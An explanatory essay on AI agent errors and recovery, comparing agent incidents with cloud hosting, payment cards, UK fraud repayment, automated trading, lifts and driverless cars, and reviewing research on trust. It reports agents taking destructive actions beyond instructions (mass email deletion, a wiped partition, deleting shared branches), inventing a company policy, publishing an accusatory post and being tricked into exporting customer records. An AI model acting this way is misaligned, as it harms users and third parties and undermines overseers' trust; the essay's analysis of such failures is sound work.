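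The deleted emails may have been recoverable, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 of them. Yue posted a screenshot of the exchange, which was transcribed by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. In it, the agent describes its next command as a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox" older than 15 February, apart from messages on a list to keep. Gmail normally holds messages in the trash for 30 days, and their owner can restore them during that time. The agent's note doesn't prove that the messages went to the trash, but it makes "irreversibly" hard to justify.

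Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### The Swedish television edit: a disputed cause

The last case may not be an agent's error. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the season two premiere of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared.

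The claim that an agent was responsible originated in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) recounts that unnamed sources told the paper the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and the agent had then supposedly wiped the edit beyond recovery. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* added that "hundreds of days" of work had been lost.

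TV4 instead blames human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). Five days after the first reports, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster had denied the claim about a rogue agent.

TV4's statement is stronger evidence than anonymous sources because it comes from a named broadcaster, although TV4 may also have reasons to play down a supplier's use of AI. Server logs could settle the matter, but without them the case should not be counted as an agent error.

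The incident is still informative about recovery because, in either version of events, nobody had a usable copy of the edit. TV4 says the season needs a complete re-edit, which implies that the original footage survived. The error is therefore recoverable, but the editing has to be repeated and the season will miss the autumn schedule. A trial restoration, which Google recommends, might have exposed the faulty backup before the edit was lost.

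### Leaks, messages and money

In these cases the main damage was to data, which a spare copy can restore almost completely. Other harms can't be repaired this way. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, with some incidents fitting several kinds. They use "agent" broadly, since in 453 of the incidents the user took part at every step, as with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system led the task.

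One of the 12 kinds, "no effective repair", covers cases in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or obtain a meaningful remedy. It applies to 42 of the 695 incidents. The share is 8% among incidents in which the system led the task and 5% among the others. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences because their counts reflect what people publish. Damage may also have gone unrepaired in some of the other 653 incidents, since many public reports never mention repair.

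Disclosure is hard both to notice and to reverse. Someone sent a financial firm's agent a request that looked like routine administration and got it to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. Zhong and colleagues found that in 8% of the reports that cover the user's awareness, the person affected never learned of the harm. Most of these cases involved the silent theft of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Unlike a customer's address, a stolen key can be replaced, so a company that notices the theft in time can make the key useless to the thief.

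Agents' messages have done harm too. After a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. When customers asked Cursor's AI support agent about a login fault, it answered by inventing a company policy. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a correction might not have brought them back.

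Financial errors vary more in how easily they can be reversed. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He could dispute the charge or keep the eggs. An attacker who got into the control panel of a trading agent had it transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse that kind of payment.

Sometimes an agent's error harms someone who has no connection with the agent. One agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. An undo button for the agent's user would have helped that member only if the booking system had recorded the old order of the queue and allowed someone to reinstate it.

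*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a second, more systematic attempt to catalogue such events. It compiles 487 records from 2022 to 2026 and separates harm that reached a real person or company from harm that researchers had only shown to be possible. Of the 285 records that came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only five involved actual harm. Another 92 records describe failures with no attacker, like the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, and 87 of these caused harm. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

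Even this registry can't supply a recovery rate. Kumar and colleagues included a field for reversibility, but too few public sources covered it to support an analysis. For 390 of the records, the sources also don't show whether a safeguard worked.

Catalogues can also keep an initial report after it is out of date. Kumar and colleagues say the Replit deletion caused "real data loss", although Lemkin had the data back within about a day. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" for PocketOS. Anyone who estimated *r* from descriptions like these would count both recoveries as failures.

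## How errors were handled as other technologies gained acceptance

Agents are too new for anyone to know how people will come to live with their errors, but older technologies have longer records. Companies keep their accounts on cloud servers, shoppers give card numbers to sellers they have never met, programs trade shares without a person approving each order, and passengers ride in lifts without operators and cars without drivers. All of these have gone wrong, sometimes badly, and people still use them.

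One explanation is that people became willing to use these technologies because they could recover well from errors. If so, the means of recovery must have arrived before wide use, and people must have adopted the technology partly for that reason, not only because it was cheap or convenient. In several of these cases, wide use came first, which counts against this explanation.

### Cloud hosting

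Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. The errors that worried customers were outages, leaks and lost data. When the market research firm IDC asked 244 technology executives and managers about cloud services in 2008, about three-quarters rated security as a serious concern, and 63% said the same of availability. Surveys like this don't show what would have changed buyers' minds.

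Cloud providers responded to outages partly with guarantees. In 2007, Amazon introduced one for its storage service that gave customers a credit of 10% of their monthly bill if uptime fell below 99.9%, and 25% if it fell below 99%. A shop that paid $200 a month and lost $5,000 in sales during an outage would have received at most $50. The guarantee gave Amazon a reason to avoid outages, but it left nearly all of the loss with the customer.

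Cloud customers also had to learn which errors they were responsible for. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early users often believed that Amazon became responsible for protecting any data they put in the cloud. Amazon taught them that the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what is in it. If a customer's administrator deletes a database, the provider has only followed an instruction, so the customer needs a backup to recover the data.

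UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems in a private cloud, a set of computers that Google reserved for it. In May 2024, Google deleted everything in that private cloud by mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff had left one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023. The system defaulted to a fixed term of one year, which nobody knew it would do, and deleted everything when the term ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested this deletion.

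UniSuper kept copies of its systems in two places to protect against outages. The deletion removed both copies, according to a statement UniSuper (2024) published during the restoration. Google's later account describes a single region with two zones, so the copies may have been less independent than UniSuper's phrase "two geographies" suggests.

The two companies also emphasise different backups. UniSuper credits copies held with another provider. Google writes that backups in its own storage service survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concluded that without an outside backup, the fund would have lost everything it kept with Google. That goes too far if Google's account is right, though the article was written before that account was available. Either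 way, the data survived because copies existed where the deletion command could not reach them.

Full restoration still took 13 days, until 15 May, according to TechSpot. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that the fund's online services were unavailable for nine days. The companies apologised to members in their statements but did not mention compensation. Google retired the internal tool, corrected the system's behaviour and checked its other private clouds for the same fault.

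The 2024 UniSuper case shows that a customer can recover from a provider's error, but it can't explain why companies moved to the cloud, because most had moved long before then. Backups and guarantees developed alongside cloud hosting, as did lower costs and the ability to rent more computers within minutes. Backups probably encouraged companies to move, since a company with its own copy of its data has less to lose if the provider fails. But no survey of buyers' fears can separate the effect of backups from the effects of these other changes.

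### Payment cards

A lost credit card could be very expensive for an American in the 1960s. Dees (1971) explains in *Consumer Protection -- Credit Card Protection Under the Truth in Lending Act* that most cards' printed terms made the holder liable for a thief's purchases until the holder reported the loss. In one case, a driver using his Texaco card for the first time left it with a service station attendant without noticing. Four months later he received a bill for $570 in purchases he had not made. The court held that he had accepted the terms by keeping and using the card, so he had to pay.

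Congress changed this in October 1970. From 24 January 1971, a cardholder owed at most $50 for unauthorized use. To collect even that, the issuer had to prove that the holder had asked for the card, that the issuer had told the holder about the liability and supplied a stamped form for reporting a loss, and that the purchase came before the holder reported the loss. Dees expected issuers to stop suing over such small sums, bear the losses themselves and pass part of the cost on to customers and merchants.

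The cap restored the cardholder's account, though not the stolen goods, and moved the loss to a company that could spread it over many customers and act to reduce theft. Before the cap, an issuer that checked cards carelessly could often bill the cardholder for the loss. Time reported that thieves had taken an estimated $30 million in goods and services from 15 large oil companies in the previous year, and described the cap as a new incentive for companies to crack down on fraud.

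A second law, the U.S. *Fair Credit Billing Act* (1974), dealt with mistaken charges. A cardholder has 60 days after a bill to dispute an error in writing. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days. The cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The monthly bill thus serves as a regular check for errors, and the 60-day window gives the cardholder time to read it. The issuer can often recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, the card networks' own procedure. A shop that charges a customer twice may therefore lose the second payment even if it ignores her complaint.

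Card use grew after these reforms. News On 6 (2000), reporting on an article in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin*, gives the share of American families with a bank-type card as 16% in 1970 and 68% in 1998. The cap can't be assumed to explain this growth, because cards were already spreading quickly without it. Dees cites figures showing that bank card debt more than doubled between the end of 1967 and the middle of 1969, from $800 million to $1.7 billion.

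Part of that early growth came from issuers mailing cards to people who had not asked for them, a practice the 1970 law also banned. Comparing card use before and after the law therefore mixes the effects of making cards safer to hold and making them harder to distribute. The cap also took effect nationwide at once, which left no group of Americans without it for comparison. It removed a good reason to refuse a card and may well have helped cards reach cautious households later, but the size of that effect can't be determined from the growth figures.

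### Bank transfers in the United Kingdom

A bank transfer is harder to reverse than a card payment, and the recipient may move the money on within minutes. Fraudsters exploit this by persuading people to make the transfer themselves, for example by posing as a builder or the victim's own bank. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The bank does what its customer asked, so there is no error in the payment system to correct.

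For years, repayment depended largely on the victim's bank. Some banks followed a voluntary code. From January to early October 2024, payment firms repaid 60% of the money lost, but Payment Expert (2026) reports that repayment rates among the 14 largest banking groups differed by up to 61 percentage points.

On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made repayment compulsory for most transfers within the UK that customers were tricked into making, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Repayment is limited to £85,000, which covers more than 99% of claims, according to FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement*. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that firms refused about 3% of claims for this reason in the first year.

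The Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on* reports that scam victims got back 88% of the losses they claimed, compared with 66% in the same period a year earlier. Firms resolved 84% of claims within five days. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the older figures cover a different set of payments. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) compares the same 88% with an industry figure of 61% for 2024, but includes the regulator's warning that the two are not directly comparable.

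An independent evaluation by Frontier Economics found that fraud losses fell under compulsory repayment, despite the risk that customers who expected their money back would take less care and fraud would increase. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73 million and reports that the policies had a net benefit in their first year. The regulator, PSR, says in *The story so far* that losses fell because the receiving firm now loses money when it gives a fraudster an account, so both firms have a reason to stop the payment.

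That explanation is plausible, but since October 2023 the regulator had also been publishing how well individual firms handled this fraud, and the evaluation covers the policies together. Repayments reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, which is compatible with a fall in fraud. The PSR explains that its repayment figures count claims when firms close them, whereas Frontier Economics dated each scam by its transaction. Repayments can therefore rise because of earlier fraud or because firms closed more claims.

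This is the best evidence in any of these histories that a recovery rule changed an outcome, in this case the amount lost. It doesn't show that the rule led more people to make transfers. The UK's instant transfer system had been running since 2008, and millions of people had relied on it for 16 years without such a guarantee.

### Automated trading

Programs already dominated American share trading by 2010, before the current rules limiting erroneous trades were introduced. At a June 2010 meeting of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, a speaker cited estimates that high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade many times a day, accounted for at least half of the volume (SEC transcripts).

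During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their levels at 2.40 p.m. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed but let many others at very poor prices stand. Someone who sold a share for $20 when it had been trading at $40, for example, did not get it back.

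Cancelling a trade reverses the trade itself, but not what either party did afterwards because of it. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares for $15 each and immediately sold them for $20, a profit of $5,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she still has to deliver 1,000 shares that she no longer owns. Buying them at the recovered price of $40 costs $40,000, and she received only $20,000 from the sale, so the attempt to undo someone else's error turns her profit into a $20,000 loss.

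Uncertainty about whether an action will be undone can make people less willing to act. Traders raised this danger when the exchanges proposed clearer rules for cancelling trades. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) records that four of the nine letters the agency received favoured keeping the trades and adjusting their prices. One letter writer warned that traders unsure of their positions may stop trading until they know which trades will stand, which leaves fewer buyers and sellers just when the market needs them. Firms had already weighed the risk of cancellation on 6 May 2010 when deciding whether to keep trading.

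The exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold on the day itself, but the new rules fixed the thresholds in advance. The exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price in an event affecting five to 19 securities, and at least 30% away in one affecting 20 or more. They would normally act within 30 minutes of detecting the error. Another new rule paused trading in any share in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

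#### Knight Capital

An error at the trading firm Knight Capital tested these rules on 1 August 2012. The program that sent the firm's orders to the market still contained a disused function, which the firm had broken in 2005 by moving a piece of code. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then activated the old function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

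According to the SEC (2013), the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Even a crude check would have caught the fault, because roughly 19,000 orders went out for each one that came in.

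The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the shares affected, Wizzard Software, had risen from $3.50 to more than $14. Most of Knight's purchases were evidently much closer to normal prices, and a rule that defines errors by price treats such purchases as ordinary trades. Knight sold the unwanted shares, a compensating action that cost it an estimated $440 million, Popper (2012) reported the next day. The firm later put the loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

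The result was reassuring for other traders. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that the new trading pauses had limited the damage and that clear cancellation rules had given the market certainty. Those who sold shares to Knight in good faith could keep their money, and the loss stayed with Knight, whose program had made the error and which had the most power to prevent it.

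#### From cancelling trades to blocking them

The exchanges have since come to rely mainly on prevention. In May 2012 the SEC approved a trial of price bands, which it made permanent in 2019. If a share trades at $20 and its bands are $18 and $22, the exchanges do not allow trades outside that range. If the price stays at $18 or $22, trading pauses for five minutes. Since 1 October 2022, trades inside the bands have stood with few exceptions, according to MIAX's notice to members, *New Clearly Erroneous Execution Rule 2621 Effective October 1, 2022* (2022).

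Price limits can fail when they are based on a wrong price. A 2022 notice in the Federal Register from the exchange NYSE Arca gives the example of a company that replaces every ten of its $5 shares with one worth $50. If the new share mistakenly opens at $5, the system correctly calculates bands of $4.50 and $5.50 from that price. It then allows sales at a tenth of the share's value and blocks sales at the right price. Exchanges therefore kept the power to cancel trades in such cases.

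Price bands also wouldn't stop most of what Knight's program did, because it could have bought millions of shares at prices inside them. Stopping it would take a limit on the number of orders or on a firm's total exposure. In a 2026 proposal to extend the bands to overnight trading, with limits of 20%, the exchanges conceded that bands could slow a share's adjustment to real news. The proposal, SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), also cites studies from the trial period that found the daytime bands had dampened volatility.

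Automated trading spread before any of these rules existed, so they cannot have caused its original spread. They might have helped keep the public in the market. In the week after the Flash Crash, investors withdrew $12.3 billion from stock funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Bond stampede turning mutual fund world on its head*. HousingWire's *Schapiro* reports that withdrawals later reached 17 weeks in a row, and that brokers told the SEC small investors had pulled back since the crash. But the economic recovery was also slowing, and InvestmentNews' *Flash crash aftermath* (2010) cites a research firm that called the withdrawals in May modest. Cancelling the worst trades evidently did not reassure everyone, but nobody knows how many more investors would have left if those trades had stood.

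### Lifts and driverless cars

Compensation cannot undo an injury. If a lift moves with its doors open and crushes a passenger's hand, compensation may pay her medical bills without restoring the use of her hand. Builders and regulators of such machines therefore have to rely mostly on prevention, and passengers have to rely mostly on the machines' safety record.

In 1854 the American manufacturer Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York and had its rope cut. A brake caught the platform almost at once. Push-button lifts that passengers operated themselves were available by the 1890s, mainly for small residential buildings, but large office buildings generally kept their operators until the 1950s. By then lifts had interlocks that prevented the car from moving with its doors open, doors that reopened when they touched someone, and a stop button and alarm within passengers'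 reach.

A strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers in September 1945 left many office workers unable to reach their desks and showed owners the risk of depending on operators. Popular histories often credit the strike with the move to automatic lifts, but owners also wanted to save on wages, and around 1950 manufacturers began selling controls that could coordinate several lifts in a busy building without an operator. Safety devices were surely necessary, since few people would board a lift that might fall, but they weren't sufficient, because the safety brake existed for almost a century before operators disappeared from large buildings.

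A stop button works well in a lift because a lift held still by its brakes is nearly always safe. Stopping is less reliably safe for a driverless car. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to make the situation safer, but it injured her further because the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

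California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the company had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had failed to point out the dragging. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country and changed the software in 950 of them. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

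A single error and Cruise's handling of it led the department to suspend the company's driverless taxis. The department objected to both the driving and the disclosure, so the suspension doesn't show which mattered more. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating driverless taxis in the city.

Waymo has since used its crash record to argue that its cars are safe. Its researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance (Kusano et al., 2025). The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 85% figure is less certain because such crashes are rare. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data.

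Even 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to measure how often the cars kill people. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that if the human rate is *p* deaths per mile, a fleet has to drive about 3/*p* miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. At the rate they used, that is 275 million miles.

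A safety record of this kind can only come from use, so the first passengers can't have chosen to ride because of it. Regulators dealt with the lack of a record by granting permission in stages, starting with tests that had a person at the wheel. Later passengers could consider the record, but they could also see that the cars were convenient, and the crash data are not enough to determine which persuaded them.

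### Where AI agents fit

The table compares these technologies with AI agents. The column on who pays refers to the initial loss, before any lawsuit or insurance claim.

| Technology | Main means of recovery | Time to notice an error | Who pays at first | Recovery or prevention, and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Restore a separate copy | Minutes for an outage, months for slow corruption | Mostly the customer | Grew together |
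| US payment cards | Repay | Often until the next monthly bill | The issuer or merchant, above $50 | Cap followed rapid early growth and may have helped later |
| UK bank transfers | Repay | Minutes to months | The sending and receiving firms, since October 2024 | Rule came after wide use |
| Automated trading | Prevent, and cancel a few trades | Seconds to minutes | The firm that made the error, if the trade stands | Rules came after wide use |
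| Lifts without operators | Prevent | At once | The injured person | Safety devices came first but were not enough |
| Driverless cars | Prevent | Usually at once | The injured person | Safety record grew with use |
| AI agents | Restore, repay or prevent, depending on the system | Seconds to months | Usually the user or the business that deployed the agent | Too early to tell |

The last row is less precise than the others because an agent has no recovery method of its own. A single request to the refund agent can involve three kinds of action, and errors in each are handled differently. If the agent changes an invoice, a saved copy may be enough to restore it, as in cloud hosting. If it sends $60 to the wrong account, the shop depends on the payment system's rules to get the money back. If it emails a customer's details to a stranger, only prevention would have helped.

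Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is also harder to divide than it was in cloud hosting, where, as SiliconANGLE points out, the provider and the customer could split it by layers of technology. An agent's mistake may involve the model's developer, the business that deployed the agent, a bank and an email service, each of which controls only part of the repair.

The older systems also had an institution that could impose a rule on both sides of a transaction. An exchange can cancel a trade for both the buyer and the seller, and a card network can take money back from a merchant even if the merchant objects. No single institution has that power over everything an agent does.

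Recognising an agent's error is also harder. An exchange can compare a price with a reference price, and a bank can ask a cardholder whether she made a purchase, but neither check would catch the refund agent's mistaken $60. The $50 cap has a related gap, because it applies only to use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Dees notes that an employer may still be bound by purchases that a dismissed employee makes with the firm's card if nobody has told the merchants about the dismissal. An agent given a card looks more like that employee than like a thief, so the cap may not cover a purchase its owner did not want.

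Of these cases, Knight's failure is the closest match to an error by an AI agent. Its program had permission to trade, sent valid orders and rapidly repeated one mistake before anyone stopped it, and most of the resulting trades were too ordinary to cancel. An agent that issues thousands of small, plausible refunds could likewise leave a shop unable to reverse most of them. Lifts are a weaker comparison because a stop button may halt an agent after it has sent the money but before it has updated the invoice.

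A business can, however, choose which row of the table a task belongs to. If an agent buys supplies with a credit card, its owner can use a set procedure to dispute the charge, but if it pays the supplier in cryptocurrency, she can only ask for the money back.

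## How people and organisations come to trust an agent

Paying by card makes an agent's bad purchase easier to reverse, but the owner still has to decide how closely to watch the agent, which depends partly on how much she trusts it. Psychologists studied how trust forms between people, and then between people and machines, long before AI agents existed.

### Good work that exceeds its permission

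In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel lines of work on the same program. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the same agent had written good code for this user for a month, how much trust it should lose would depend on what that trust was based on.

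Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people who work together judge each other by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area, benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity means keeping to principles that this person accepts. The month of good code is evidence of the agent's ability, and the deletion hardly weakens that evidence, because the command did what the agent intended. The deletion damages trust in the agent's integrity, because the user expected it to stay within its instructions. Benevolence is harder to apply to a program. A user may still see the deletion as a clumsy attempt to help and forgive it, as they might forgive a keen new employee, although the next vague request could end the same way.

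Lee and See's 2004 review adapted these ideas to machines and called them performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The agent's performance was good, and tidying branches is a normal use of a programming agent. The fault was in the process, because the agent guessed what a vague instruction covered when it could have asked. This suggests the narrow remedy of making the agent ask the user before it deletes anything that other people share.

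Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in Automation* and sorted the influences on trust by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, the risk, the person's workload and their confidence in doing the job themselves. Learned trust comes from what the person already knows about the system and from using it. A cautious programmer might never have let the agent delete anything without approval, while a colleague with a deadline might have allowed it on a hobby project but not on a customer's live system. Both would learn about the agent from seeing it delete the branches. Hoff and Bashir also report that people lose more trust in a system when it fails at a task that looks easy than when it fails at a hard one, and most programmers would think it easy to leave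 other people's branches alone.

The user has good reason to keep relying on the agent's code while withdrawing its permission to delete shared branches. A user who trusted the agent equally for every task would either lose its useful coding work or leave it with too much access despite its carelessness.

### Losing confidence after an error

People don't always respond to errors so selectively. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In three of them, the task was to predict how well business school applicants would do, and participants and a statistical model had the same data about each applicant. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, some made predictions themselves and learned how they had done, some did both, and some did neither.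 All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or on a person's.

In the first experiment, about two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business school experiments, and nearly twice as much in two experiments on airline passenger numbers. Even participants who had watched the model do better than a person were less likely to choose it, and so gave up money on average. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made similar mistakes. Many also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes.

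Later experiments narrowed this finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust a model's forecasts of students' test scores. About 70% of those who could adjust the forecasts chose to use the model, compared with about half of those who could not. Raising the limit on each adjustment from two percentile points to ten made little difference. A little control was apparently enough to make people tolerate the model's errors.

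In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making estimates gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. These participants generally received no feedback on the advice, so the result is compatible with the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) showed that an algorithm that has erred can regain some of its users' reliance if they see it improve with experience.

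All of these experiments concerned predictions, and a wrong prediction changed nothing except a small payment. Even an excellent forecaster is often slightly wrong, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. A user has more reason for concern when an agent deletes shared branches without permission, because the same behaviour could cause harm in other tasks. Still, a shop should compare error rates before dropping its refund agent over one bad refund, because the employees who would replace it may make bad refunds more often. The experiments also made every error visible, whereas a user may keep trusting an agent that wrongly reports success until someone checks.

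### How people supervise a programming agent

The most detailed evidence on how trust changes over months of real use comes from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. The study used a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents, which Anthropic could examine only one at a time, and data from its programming agent, Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. The findings about experience come from Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025.

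By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong.

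That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to stop a mistake. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Longer turns may also explain part of the rise. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as less experienced users' turns, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action.

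Most turns lasted under a minute, but the longest ones grew. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's own staff, at least, had some reason to intervene less. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

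The agent also returns control to the user by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A user who stops approving every action is partly trusting the agent to ask when it should. The attempt to delete the shared branches shows that an agent can fail to do so.

Among the customers' own agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

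Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where people can test an agent's work and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. Even if all the calls judged irreversible (0.8% of the total) came from the other half, the rate there would be only about 1.6%. The rate could be far higher in one small field, such as customer service. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, which may include law and medicine.

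### Trust, convenience or different users

The rise in auto-approval shows that users relied on the agent more, and Anthropic suggests this reflects a steady accumulation of trust. However, users were not asked how much they trusted the agent. Some may have switched off approval requests because they were tired of answering them, and others may have taken a while to find the setting. Either would produce a gradual rise without any change in trust.

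The people with 750 sessions may also differ from the beginners. They signed up after 19 September and the study appeared on 18 February, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Someone whose files the agent ruined in the first week would probably not be among them. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always use auto-approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the share using it rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their mind. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix again.

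A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), helps to separate some of these explanations. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. A change in how much people delegate could therefore partly reflect this shift in tasks.

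But each message from a user who seemed to be a novice at the task set off about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for experts. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. An expert can describe a job precisely enough for the agent to continue alone, and can judge the result quickly, so long runs make sense even if the expert's general opinion of the agent has not changed.

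Trust, convenience, skill and the departure of unhappy users probably all contributed to the rise, but the published figures don't show how much each did. A study could estimate this better by following the same people from their first session, asking about their trust along the way, and randomly giving some of them a different default setting. Both of Anthropic's data sets predate the models now in use, so the percentages may have changed.

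### From reading to acting

A programmer can change an agent's permissions in a moment, but an organisation usually has to persuade managers, lawyers and sometimes regulators first. A common approach is to widen the permissions in stages. The online shop could start by allowing its refund agent only to read orders and answer employees' questions. The agent could then draft refunds and messages for employees to carry out. Later, it could issue a refund itself once an employee had approved it. Finally, it could act alone while employees checked a sample of its refunds afterwards.

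Each stage gives incomplete evidence about the next. While the agent only writes drafts, the shop can count how often employees change them, but it can't learn how the agent handles an unclear reply from the billing system, which the agent has not yet used. Once employees approve its actions, a high approval rate may mean that the refunds are right or that employees have stopped reading them. Reviewing only a sample avoids much of the checking, but the shop will find some errors late and others never.

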